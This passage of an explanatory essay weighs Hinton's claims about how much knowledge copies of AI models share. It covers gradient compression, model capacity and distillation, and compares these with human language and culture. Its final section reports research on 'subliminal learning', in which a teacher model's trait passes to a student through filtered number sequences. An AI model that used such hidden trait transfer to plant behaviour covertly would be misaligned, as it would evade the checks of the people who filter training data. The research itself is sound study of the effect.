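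These totals cover only language, and people also learn by looking and doing. Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning from the senses adds much. In their example, the brains of kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180. That change amounts to log₂(180/40), or about two bits of information. But this is a single simple statistic, so it is weak evidence of how much a person learns from years of seeing.

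### Why people cannot average their brains

Nobody can read out or reset all the connection strengths in a living human brain, and language would be too slow to transmit them. Zheng and Meister estimate that a brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that specifying each one's strength takes about five bits. Dictating those 500 trillion bits at 39 bits per second would take about 400,000 years. They think a brain needs to store far fewer than 500 trillion bits, but that figure is the right order of magnitude for a plain list of the strengths.

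A perfect brain scanner would remove this obstacle, but the connections in two brains would still not correspond. The human genome contains at most six billion bits, about 80,000 times too few to specify every synapse separately, so genes can only set general rules, such as which types of neuron connect to each other. In the retina, for example, many millions of neurons belong to only about 100 types. Within those rules, chance and experience determine the individual connections, so no neuron in one person's cortex has an exact counterpart in another's.

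Experience can also change what a whole brain region does. Xie and Alanwar report that in people born blind, the part of the cortex that normally handles vision processes sentences. Averaging such a brain with a sighted person's would mix connections that serve different functions, as with the earlier two-unit network and its twin.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a much easier case. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each one by name in every worm, so averaging would not require a search for matching units. But Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms in 2021 and found substantial differences in their connections.

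This shows that worms with the same genes and the same neurons can still be wired differently. Averaging two worms' connections could still work, because copies of a neural network that train separately also end up with different weights and can still average well. It depends on whether each connection does the same job in both worms, which is plausible. In people, there is no list of matching connections to start from.

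Human brains resemble one another on a larger scale. Xie and Alanwar cite a study in which people listened to the same story in English, Chinese or French, and the brain activity of all three groups fitted into a shared space of concepts. This resemblance helps people understand each other, but it doesn't give them the matching individual connections that averaging needs.

### What listeners already know

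Counting bits understates how much language conveys, because the listener supplies most of the content. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook, a table that speaker and listener both hold. The word "car" takes a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. People who talk together often shorten their messages further. In one experiment, pairs repeatedly described abstract figures to each other, and "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" became "the ice skater".

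So a hundred bits can call up far more than a hundred bits of knowledge, but only knowledge the listener already has. Someone who has never seen a car needs a long explanation of what the word means. Learning a vocabulary is also slow: a 20-year-old American knows about 42,000 words and has taken two decades to learn them.

People's codebooks don't match exactly, either. A study cited by Xie and Alanwar found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, and each person assumed that others shared their own. Copies of a network have the same shortcut without this mismatch, because their codebooks are identical.

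### Short rules with large effects

A message can also change far more behaviour than its length suggests. The rule for adding numbers column by column fits into a few sentences, or several hundred bits, and works for numbers of any length. A table of sums for all pairs of four-digit numbers alone would need 81 million entries. Similarly, a reader may need only an hour to check a proof that took years to find.

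Mathematicians compress further by naming long expressions. Xie and Alanwar describe a measurement of this in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. As definitions build on other definitions, their length on the page stays about the same, but their length with every name replaced by its definition grows exponentially.

This is a good reason not to measure a message's value by its number of bits. One sentence that states a new rule can be more useful than gigabytes of examples. But the listener still has to work out what follows from the rule, and the advantage is limited to knowledge that can be stated briefly. Nobody has a short rule for recognising a friend's face or riding a bicycle.

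Putting such knowledge into words can even impair it. Xie and Alanwar report a replication in which 22 laboratories had people describe a face 20 minutes after seeing it in a video. These people were 16 percentage points less likely to pick the face out of a line-up than people who had not described it. The difference was only 4 points when people described the face straight after the video.

### Writing and culture

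Conversation limits a speaker to a few listeners, but a book can have millions of readers, including people born after the author's death. This weakens any comparison that treats human teaching as one person talking to another. Each reader still has to read the whole text, though. At 238 words a minute, a typical reading speed for non-fiction, a 100,000-word book takes seven hours, so a million readers spend seven million hours taking in the same 600,000 bits.

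Over generations, communities build up knowledge that no member could have produced alone. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, call such a community a *collective brain*. They argue that new ideas come largely from people recombining what they have learned from others, so larger and better connected societies tend to innovate more.

Language itself grew this way. Xie and Alanwar describe how, within two cohorts of pupils, deaf children at a school in Nicaragua turned their separate home signs into a language with hierarchical structure. In laboratory experiments, an invented language passed along a chain of learners becomes easier to learn and more regular without anyone designing it to.

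Cultural accumulation is the best human counterpart to weight sharing. Through it, people pool knowledge on an enormous scale, so comparing thousands of copies with one person is unfair to people. Much of what language models know comes from that pooled knowledge, because they train largely on text that people wrote.

A society's knowledge is spread across its members. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" correctly, because other people can tell the trees apart. This division of labour lets people benefit from expertise without acquiring it. Every child also has to learn the language and the basics of the culture from scratch, while a new copy of a network starts with everything the others have learned.

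## How much of what the copies exchange is knowledge?

When copies of a trillion-weight model average their gradients, each message contains 16 trillion *raw bits*. It contains far fewer *useful bits*, which measure the information that is new to the copies receiving it. The useful bits cannot exceed the surprisal of the text that the copies have just processed, which is hundreds to millions of times smaller than the message. Engineers have found that they can shrink the messages a hundredfold or more with little harm to learning. Measured in useful bits, the advantage over human language is still very large, but well below Hinton's "billions of times".

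### An upper limit on useful bits

If a copy processes a million tokens with an average surprisal of 2 bits each, it takes in at most 2 million bits of new information, but its gradient is eight million times that size.

The limit holds because the copy could send its text instead of its gradient. All the copies have the same weights, so they make the same predictions. The copy can therefore compress the text to 2 million bits with arithmetic coding, which uses about as many bits for each token as the token's surprisal. The other copies can decode the text with their own predictions and compute exactly the same gradient from it. All 16 trillion bits of the gradient can therefore be computed from those 2 million bits and the weights that the receivers already have.

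*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines memorisation in a way that sets the same limit. The amount a model memorises is the entropy of the training data, which is its expected surprisal, minus the entropy that remains for someone who has the trained model. This difference can't be larger than the original entropy of the data.

If 10,000 copies each process a different million tokens, together they take in at most 20 billion bits. The average that each copy receives is still 16 trillion bits long, 800 times as much. Their combined batch of 10 billion tokens would be much larger than the largest one mentioned earlier, MiniMax-01's 128 million. A batch of 128 million tokens contains at most 256 million new bits, or 1/62,500 of the length of the average.

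The figure of 2 bits per token is an assumption. The models with about 7 billion weights discussed earlier had a perplexity of 11 to 13 on Wikipedia text, which is roughly 3.6 bits per token, and a much larger model should predict better. All the limits would double at 4 bits per token, a small change compared with factors of thousands.

The number of useful bits is probably well below the limit. Much of what is surprising in a text is arbitrary, such as a typing error or a stranger's phone number, and doesn't help predict any other text. Different copies also learn many of the same things, which is why increasing the batch beyond the critical size helps so little.

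### How far the messages can shrink

Even if most of the raw bits are redundant, compressing the numbers without losing any information speeds up the exchange only a little. The software described in *ZipCCL* (2026) compresses them this way, and it made communication at most 1.35 times faster. Large reductions in data come from sending approximate numbers and correcting the errors later.

In *1-Bit Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2014), Seide, Fu and colleagues trained speech recognition networks with every gradient value rounded to a single bit. Each copy recorded the rounding error and added it to its next gradient, a technique called *error feedback*. Accuracy fell slightly or not at all.

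Error feedback also lets copies send only the largest values. Suppose copies send a value only when it exceeds 1, and one weight has a gradient of 0.3 at every step. The copy's stored total grows to 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.9, and at the fourth step the copy sends 1.2, so the information arrives late but complete. If another weight's gradient alternates between +0.3 and −0.3, its stored total never reaches 1, so the copy never sends it and some of the noise cancels without taking up space in a message.

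Lin, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Gradient Compression*, sent only one gradient value in a thousand this way. The gradient of the image network ResNet-50 shrank from 97 megabytes to 0.35, and its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.15%, compared with 75.96% without compression. Most weights then changed only once every 600 to 1,000 steps, which Lin and colleagues point out amounts to using a larger batch for those weights. The method needed refining, because a plain version lost more than a percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10.

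*DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to language models. Each copy keeps a running average of its own gradients, transforms it in blocks much as JPEG compression transforms an image, and sends the few largest results from each block. For a model with about a billion weights, this cut the data each GPU sent per step from 2,417 megabytes to 55. The resulting model scored 47% on HellaSwag, compared with 43% for one trained the ordinary way. With 3.4 megabytes per step, the score was 41%.

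Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined error feedback with DiLoCo's infrequent exchanges. In their method, SparseLoCo, each copy trains alone for some steps, then sends the largest few per cent of its weight changes, rounded to two bits each, and carries the rest over to the next round. They trained models with 512 million weights on 10 billion tokens, divided among eight copies. The table compares the size of their messages with the surprisal of the text that a copy processed between exchanges, assuming 3.9 bits per token, which corresponds to the loss at the end of training.

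| Method | Bits sent per exchange | Surprisal of the text since the last exchange | Ratio | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging at every step | 8.2 billion | 2 million | 4,000 | 2.69 |
| DeMo, 0.8% of values sent | 80 million | 2 million | 39 | 2.83 |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 4.1 billion | 31 million | 130 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.1% of values sent | 138 million | 31 million | 4.5 | 2.70 |
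| SparseLoCo, 0.8% of values sent | 44 million | 31 million | 1.4 | 2.79 |

In the fourth row, the message is only 4.5 times as long as the limit on its useful content, and the model is practically as good as one trained with gradient averaging, so most of the other bits in the gradients weren't needed for learning. But a message close to the limit may not be mostly knowledge. Part of it only identifies which weights the values belong to, and the limit includes surprising but useless details.

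SparseLoCo did better than DiLoCo, which sends every change. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that leaving out the small changes reduces interference between the copies, as it does when TIES merges specialists. When the copies sent a random 3.1% of the values instead of the largest ones, the loss rose from 2.70 to 2.98. When they rounded the values to one bit instead of two, training failed, with a loss of 4.79.

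The message grows with the size of the model, while the surprisal depends mainly on how much text the copies process, so the ratio of message length to surprisal should be higher for larger models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants, each with at least eight GPUs, exchanged weight changes every 30 steps. They sent one value in 64, using two bits for the value and twelve for its position. This reduced each participant's message 146-fold, from 2.3 trillion bits to about 16 billion. Between exchanges, a participant processed 11.8 million tokens, or about 24 million bits of surprisal at 2 bits each. The message was still about 670 times as long as that limit.

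The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained in a datacentre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, scoring 80.6% on HellaSwag against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues note that the two runs also used different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

Researchers disagree about how much gradients can be compressed without harming training. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that when copies exchange gradients at every step, compression beyond about 32- to 64-fold tends to harm training. The DeMo result in the table is consistent with this, since a hundredfold reduction raised the loss from 2.69 to 2.83. But in *SCAPE*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) held back 99% of the values at every step when they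 trained models with 345 and 500 million weights, and the final loss stayed close to that of ordinary training. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Bit-Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2026) derives the minimum number of steps training needs when each gradient has a fixed budget of bits, but only for simple quadratic losses, so this theory does not settle the question.

### Weights that barely change

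Exact compression works very well in reinforcement learning, where some copies generate answers while others learn from the scores and then send out their new weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, are identical before and after a training step, so only the remaining 1% or so need to be sent.

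The cause is rounding. The 16-bit format can register a change only if it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004, and a typical step in this kind of training moves it by 0.000003, so the stored number changes only after about 13 steps in the same direction. The learning copies keep a more precise version in which the small steps add up. For a model with 7 billion weights, sending only the numbers that had changed cut the message from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the receivers ended up with exactly the right weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold saving.

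The useful bits are fewer still, because a copy that generates its own answer learns nothing about the world from the answer's text. The new information is in the score, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to training software, puts it at roughly one bit per attempt. In the reinforcement learning experiment described earlier, the largest batch with which the model still learned efficiently had 1,024 problems with eight answers each. If each answer is scored only as right or wrong, the scores from that batch contain at most 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte.

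### An update from a single byte

*Just One Byte (Per Gradient)* (Zelikman, Huang and colleagues, 2023) went furthest in shrinking the messages. Its copies do not use backpropagation. Each machine generates a random change to all the weights from an agreed starting number, then measures the loss with the change added and with it subtracted. The difference shows whether the change lowers or raises the loss and how strongly, and the machine sends that result to the others as one byte. The other machines have the same starting number, so they can generate the same change and apply it with the sign and strength that the byte indicates.

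When Zelikman and colleagues trained their model, all 6.7 billion of its weights changed, but only one byte for each random change to the weights came from the data. They calculated that sending full gradients between four machines would have taken about 250 terabytes with a naive method and 16 with a better one.

Each test yields very little progress because a random direction in a space of 6.7 billion dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that the method generally needs far more computation than gradient descent. They tested it only on fine-tuning an already trained model to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and the results don't suggest that training a model from scratch this way would be practical.

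### How much a weight can store

A model's capacity also limits how much it can keep from the exchanges. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training small language models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because no sequence helps to predict another, a model can only memorise them. If a sequence takes only 4 bits to encode with the trained model, the model has stored the other 700.

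As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Weight precision made little difference. Models with 16-bit weights stored 3.5 bits per weight on average, and models with 32-bit weights stored 3.8.

Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of 2 bits per weight from experiments with invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-sequence test in a different set-up and found only 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2 bits per weight in small sets of weights added to an existing model. These figures are lower bounds on what a network can store, because longer or better training might fit in more.

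By these estimates, a model with a trillion weights could store between 0.8 and 3.6 trillion bits, or roughly 100 to 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in Morris and colleagues' capacity test had at most 20 million weights. Even at the upper estimate, a single gradient message of 16 trillion bits is more than four times the model's capacity. If the model filled that capacity evenly over 100,000 training steps, each exchange would add 36 million bits to what it stores, about 1/440,000 of the message's size.

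The model can't keep all the new information in its training text either. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion weights and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At around 30 bits per weight, it puts the capacity at about 3 bits per token. But a weight that takes up 30 bits of memory stores far less data than that. At 3.6 bits per weight, the capacity is 0.36 bits per token, less than a fifth of the assumed surprisal of 2 bits.

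A model that can't memorise all its training text can store only some of what is in it. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to store patterns that many passages share. The number of bits stored is a poor measure of knowledge, partly because a shared pattern can reduce total surprisal by far more bits than it takes to store. For example, a pattern that takes a million bits to store and lowers the surprisal of every token by a thousandth of a bit lowers the total by 10 billion bits over 10 trillion tokens.

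### What counting bits leaves out

Hinton could reply, with good reason, that an update is more useful than the text it came from because it also contains the result of computation. A large number determines its prime factors, for example, but a computer can take months to find them. Telling someone who has the number what its factors are adds no bits of information but saves all that work. Morris and colleagues mention a measure called "usable" information, which accounts for this by depending on how much computing power the receiver has.

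If the copies exchanged compressed text instead of gradients, traffic per copy would fall from 16 trillion bits to 2 million. But to arrive at the same weights, each of the 10,000 copies would have to process all 10 billion tokens itself, instead of only its own million. The much larger gradients let the copies share that computation.

A copy that sends an update also doesn't have to decide what is worth passing on, unlike a teacher, who has to choose what a pupil needs and put it into words. Backpropagation calculates a change for every weight, whether or not anyone could describe what the weight does. Compression methods do select what to send, but they use a simple rule, sending the largest values and holding the others back for later.

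The value of a message depends on what the model can already do as well as on the message's length. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why reinforcement learning improves language models so much even though a very long attempt may produce only one score. *Bits That Count* offers a partial explanation. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were in many cases enough to bring out most of its best performance. Teaching it a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more bits.

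These points show that counting useful bits understates what an update is worth. But the 16 trillion figure doesn't measure the saved work either, because it depends only on the number of weights and the precision of each one. It would be the same whether the copies had processed one sentence or a billion. Counting useful bits also understates the worth of human language, since reading a proof saves the reader the work of finding it.

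### The ratio to human language, recalculated

Hinton's hundred bits per sentence is a measure of surprisal, so the comparable figure for copies is the surprisal of the text they processed for an exchange, not the length of the message they send. The table shows how much the two figures differ for a trillion-weight model.

| What is counted in one exchange | Bits | Equivalent in 100-bit sentences |
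|---|---|---|
| Length of the message | 16 trillion | 160 billion |
| Surprisal of the text, 10,000 copies with a million tokens each | 20 billion | 200 million |
| Surprisal of the text, batch of 128 million tokens | 256 million | 2.6 million |
| Lasting storage, spread evenly over 100,000 exchanges | 36 million | 360,000 |
| Surprisal of one copy's million tokens | 2 million | 20,000 |

The range of the surprisal figures includes Hinton's "millions of times" from the Bristol lecture but not his "billions." The third row is probably the most realistic for a large training run today.

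The ratio is smaller over a whole training run, because people use language all their lives. Ten trillion tokens at 2 bits each contain 20 trillion bits. A person who has taken in 400 million words by the age of 20, the top of the range given earlier, has received about 2.4 billion bits at 6 bits per word. The model has therefore received about 8,000 times as much, and could have stored up to 1,500 times as much as the person heard. This agrees well with Hinton's other statement, that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. If anything, it understates the difference in the amount of text, because the model predicts better and its tokens therefore count for fewer bits than the person's words.

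Several things produce this advantage, and one is the speed at which each participant processes text. In Lidin and colleagues' run, whose timings are known, each participant processed 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, or almost 10,000 tokens per second. An adult reading non-fiction at 238 words a minute reads about five tokens per second, so each participant was about 1,900 times as fast. This speed does not depend on sharing, because a single copy on the same eight GPUs would be just as fast.

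Sharing then multiplied the speed by the number of participants, up to 20. The exchanges took only 70 seconds out of every 21 minutes, so little of the gain was lost in waiting, and the group processed text about 35,000 times as fast as one person reads. Twenty people could also read 20 different books at the same time, but to know all 20 as well as their own, each would have to read the other 19, which takes 133 hours at seven hours per book. Summarising the books for one another would save time but lose most of the content.

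Copies that average their gradients after every step lose nothing in the exchange. The participants in this run trained apart for 30 steps and compressed their changes 146-fold, so their exchange was less exact. By this reckoning, the value of sharing equals the number of copies that still have something new to contribute. That number was at most 20 in this run, and the critical batch size limits it in any run.

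## How well does distillation move knowledge between different models?

Averaging works only among copies of one model. Distillation also works between models that differ in size, design and starting point, because the student network learns from the teacher's outputs and never uses its weights. The student has to train to acquire what a copy could get by adding an update to its weights, and it usually ends up somewhat worse than its teacher. But imitation can take far less computing than the original learning. In one test, a student acquired its teacher's mathematical skill with 50 to 100 times less computing than the teacher had needed.

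### Soft targets

When a network trains on labelled pictures, each picture has one correct answer, and the loss ignores how the network spreads the remaining probability over the wrong ones. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argued that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers are informative. A network that recognises a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far larger one than it gives to "carrot". These ratios show which things the network treats as similar, and so how it generalises. Hinton and colleagues therefore trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called *soft targets*.

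The difficulty is that the probabilities of wrong answers are often so small that they hardly affect the loss. A setting called the *temperature*, T, makes them larger. The last layer of a network computes a score z for each possible answer, and this formula turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The slides *Dark knowledge*, by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, use a picture of a dog as an example. The first row of the table shows the probabilities from the slides, and the second applies the formula with T = 5.

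| Temperature | Dog | Cat | Cow | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.009 |

At temperature 1, the student mostly learns that the picture is a dog but might be a cat. At temperature 5, it also learns that a dog looks more like a cow than a car. The teacher and student use the same high temperature during distillation, and the student returns to temperature 1 afterwards. If the correct answers are available, it helps to add a second, smaller loss term that rewards the student for predicting them. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied them by T² to keep the two terms balanced.

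### The digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. A large network trained on images shifted by up to two pixels made 67 errors on the test set, while a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, closing 91% of the gap. The small network never trained on shifted images, so it must have acquired what the large network learned from them through the large network's probabilities.

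They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of these errors occurred because the bias, a number the network adds to its score for "3", was much too low. After they raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, such as a 2 that looks slightly like a 3. A student trained only on 7s and 8s got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, and 13.2% after a similar correction. These corrected scores are slightly optimistic because Hinton and colleagues chose the corrections that worked best on the test set itself.

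The speech experiments come closer to pooling. Ten networks with the same design but different random starting weights each classified 58.9% of short slices of speech correctly. Averaging their weights would have ruined their accuracy, as the earlier experiments on shared starting points show, but averaging their outputs raised it to 61.1%. A single network of the same size, distilled from that average, reached 60.8%.

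Soft targets also let a network learn from much less data. According to the slides, a speech network trained on 3% of the recordings peaked at 44.5% accuracy with ordinary labels and reached 57.0% with soft targets from a trained network.

Networks can also learn from one another while they are still training. Ten small networks trained separately on the digits averaged 158 errors. When each also had to match the group's average output, they averaged 126. All ten trained on the same digits, so this shows that networks with unrelated weights can benefit from one another's outputs, but not that they can pool knowledge of different subjects this way.

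### How much the student receives per token

The correct label for one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits on average. A token that a language model picks from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits on average, and usually far fewer, because a student that already knows the language can predict most of it. The teacher's full list for the same position has 100,000 probabilities, which take up 1.6 million bits at 16 bits each.

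Over a million tokens, the full lists of probabilities add up to 1.6 trillion bits, a tenth the size of the gradient of a trillion-weight model. So distillation transfers little information only when the student receives just the text, which is what users of a commercial chatbot normally get.

As with gradients, most of the raw bits carry little information, because almost all the probabilities on the list are close to zero. Sending only the ten most likely tokens takes about 330 bits, since each token needs 17 bits to identify it and 16 for its probability. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that cuts traffic in a similar way, by requesting full lists from the teacher only when training needs them.

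### Distilling a whole education

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what distillation saves when the student starts from random weights. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. Their formula for the cost has three parts:

cost ≈ 3 × F_S × D_S + F_T × D_S + 3 × F_T × D_T

F_S and F_T are the amounts of arithmetic it takes to run one token through the student and the teacher. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first part is the student's training, which takes three times as much arithmetic as running the model because of backpropagation. The second is the teacher's work in computing probabilities for the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training.

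Suppose a student with 1 billion weights trains on 20 billion tokens, using probabilities from a teacher with 10 billion weights that was trained on 200 billion tokens. If one unit is the compute needed to run a billion tokens through the student, and training takes three times as much compute per token as running a model, then training the student takes 60 units, computing the teacher's probabilities takes 200, and training the teacher took 6,000. Distillation therefore takes 260 units, about 1/23 of the compute used to train the teacher. But with the same 260 units, the student could have trained without a teacher on 87 billion tokens instead of 20 billion.

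Even without counting the computing used by the teacher, Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation produced a better student than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of computing, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary training did at least as well. If someone has to train the teacher first and uses it for only one student, ordinary training is always better.

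A better teacher doesn't always help, either. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a gap. The gap narrows as the student grows and trains on more text, but it widens as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Past some point the gap grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Hinton's figures for bits don't reflect this limit, which comes from the student's capacity rather than the channel.

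### Distilling a skill

The savings are much larger when the student already has broad general training and lacks a particular skill. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained Alibaba's existing Qwen models and Meta's existing Llama models on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the paper reports scores of 28.9% for a Qwen student with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% for one with 7 billion, 69.7% for 14 billion and 72.6% for 32 billion, and 70.0% for a Llama student with 70 billion. With small models, distillation also gave better results than reinforcement learning alone.

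A student that only imitates finished answers has a weakness, which the AI company Thinking Machines explains with chess. Watching a grandmaster teaches strong moves, but in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and hearing only who won. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token:

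score = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

Training makes tokens with a high score more likely and tokens with a low score less likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, cites these results for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a teacher's answers | 55.0% | not reported |
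| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, starting from a student that had already imitated 400,000 answers and scored 60%. Raising the score to 70% took about 77,000 problems with on-policy distillation and, by extrapolation, would have taken about 2 million with further imitation. On-policy distillation used about a ninth as much computing as further imitation would have if the teacher's answers already existed, and about a thirtieth as much if the teacher still had to generate them.

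In the cleanest comparison, the teacher was a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights after 70 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the student was the same model before those steps. The student caught up in fewer than ten steps of distillation. Each step also took less compute, so distillation reduced the total compute by a factor of 50 to 100.

After distillation on 5,120 graded attempts at a single exercise about limits, the student's AIME score approximately matched the teacher's. One exercise can't contain the mathematics that the AIME problems need, so the student must already have had most of that knowledge and learned through distillation to use it.

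New facts are harder to distil this way. Thinking Machines trained a model on its internal documents, and the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. When ordinary chat data was mixed into the training, the scores were 36% and 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised them to 41% and 83%. Most of the new facts came from direct training on the documents, and distillation mainly restored an old skill. Thinking Machines also considers it very difficult to distil what a model learns in its initial training on text, because that stage requires a vast amount of information.

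### Combining several teachers

Distillation can also combine specialist models, as an alternative to merging. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers, each specialized in a different field, which graded the student's answers token by token. This should avoid the conflicts between weight changes that degrade merged models, because a single network trains on all the subjects and can reach weights that work for them together, but it requires another training run.

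A weak model can even teach a stronger one. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, used reinforcement learning to improve a model with 1.5 billion weights until it scored 51.3 on AIME 2024. A student with 7 billion weights already scored 56.7, and ordinary on-policy distillation from the small model lowered its score to about 50. The student improved when it instead imitated only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model's probabilities. Task arithmetic uses a similar idea, but it requires networks of the same shape.

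### How much slower than sharing weights?

Hinton is right that distillation is far less efficient than sharing gradients or weights when the models are copies of one another. In the Thinking Machines test, teacher and student started with the same weights, so adding the teacher's weight change to the student's weights would have given the student the skill exactly, without any training. Distillation took several training steps to reach about the same score.

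The difference grows with the number of models. If 10,000 unrelated models pooled their knowledge by distillation, each would have to train on examples from all the others' subjects, which is much of the work that copies avoid by averaging their gradients.

Models that are not copies can't share weights, so the alternative to distillation is learning the same thing again. When the student lacks only a skill, distillation is better by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 in the comparisons above. When the student has to learn everything from the beginning, the advantage is small or absent. Distillation also commonly loses some of the teacher's ability. The digit student made seven more errors than its teacher, and R1's student with 1.5 billion weights scored less than half as much as those with 14 billion or more.

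### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shared starting weights can matter even when models exchange only text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in an experiment summarised in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). A teacher model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to owls and trained a student model on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. This effect, which they called *subliminal learning*, occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model.

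Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. It holds for small changes and small training steps, and it requires that teacher and student begin with the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common start by a small change Δ, and J lists how strongly each output responds to each weight on some set of inputs. On those inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying this movement by Δ, entry by entry, and adding up the products shows whether it points the same way as the teacher's change:

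Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. For example, suppose one weight influences both the numbers a model writes and how much it likes owls. Training the teacher to like owls raised this weight from 1 to 1.2. A student that starts at 1 and learns to imitate the teacher's numbers will also move towards 1.2, so it will like owls more too. In a model with different starting weights, the same weight need not influence both.

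The effect is real but fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 7 billion weights on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves. They used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. In the best case with Qwen's standard instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When the test instructions differed from the training instructions, the share was 12.9% or 19.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

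Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. Blank and colleagues argue that transfer between different models fails because the student learns a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to the trait, and different models represent the same trait with different directions.

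*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer even between unrelated models. The study compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased one. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and by how many percentage points that animal's probability typically rose in them. The teachers and students are small Pythia models, except in the last row, where one of the two is an OLMo model.

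| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Typical rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 |

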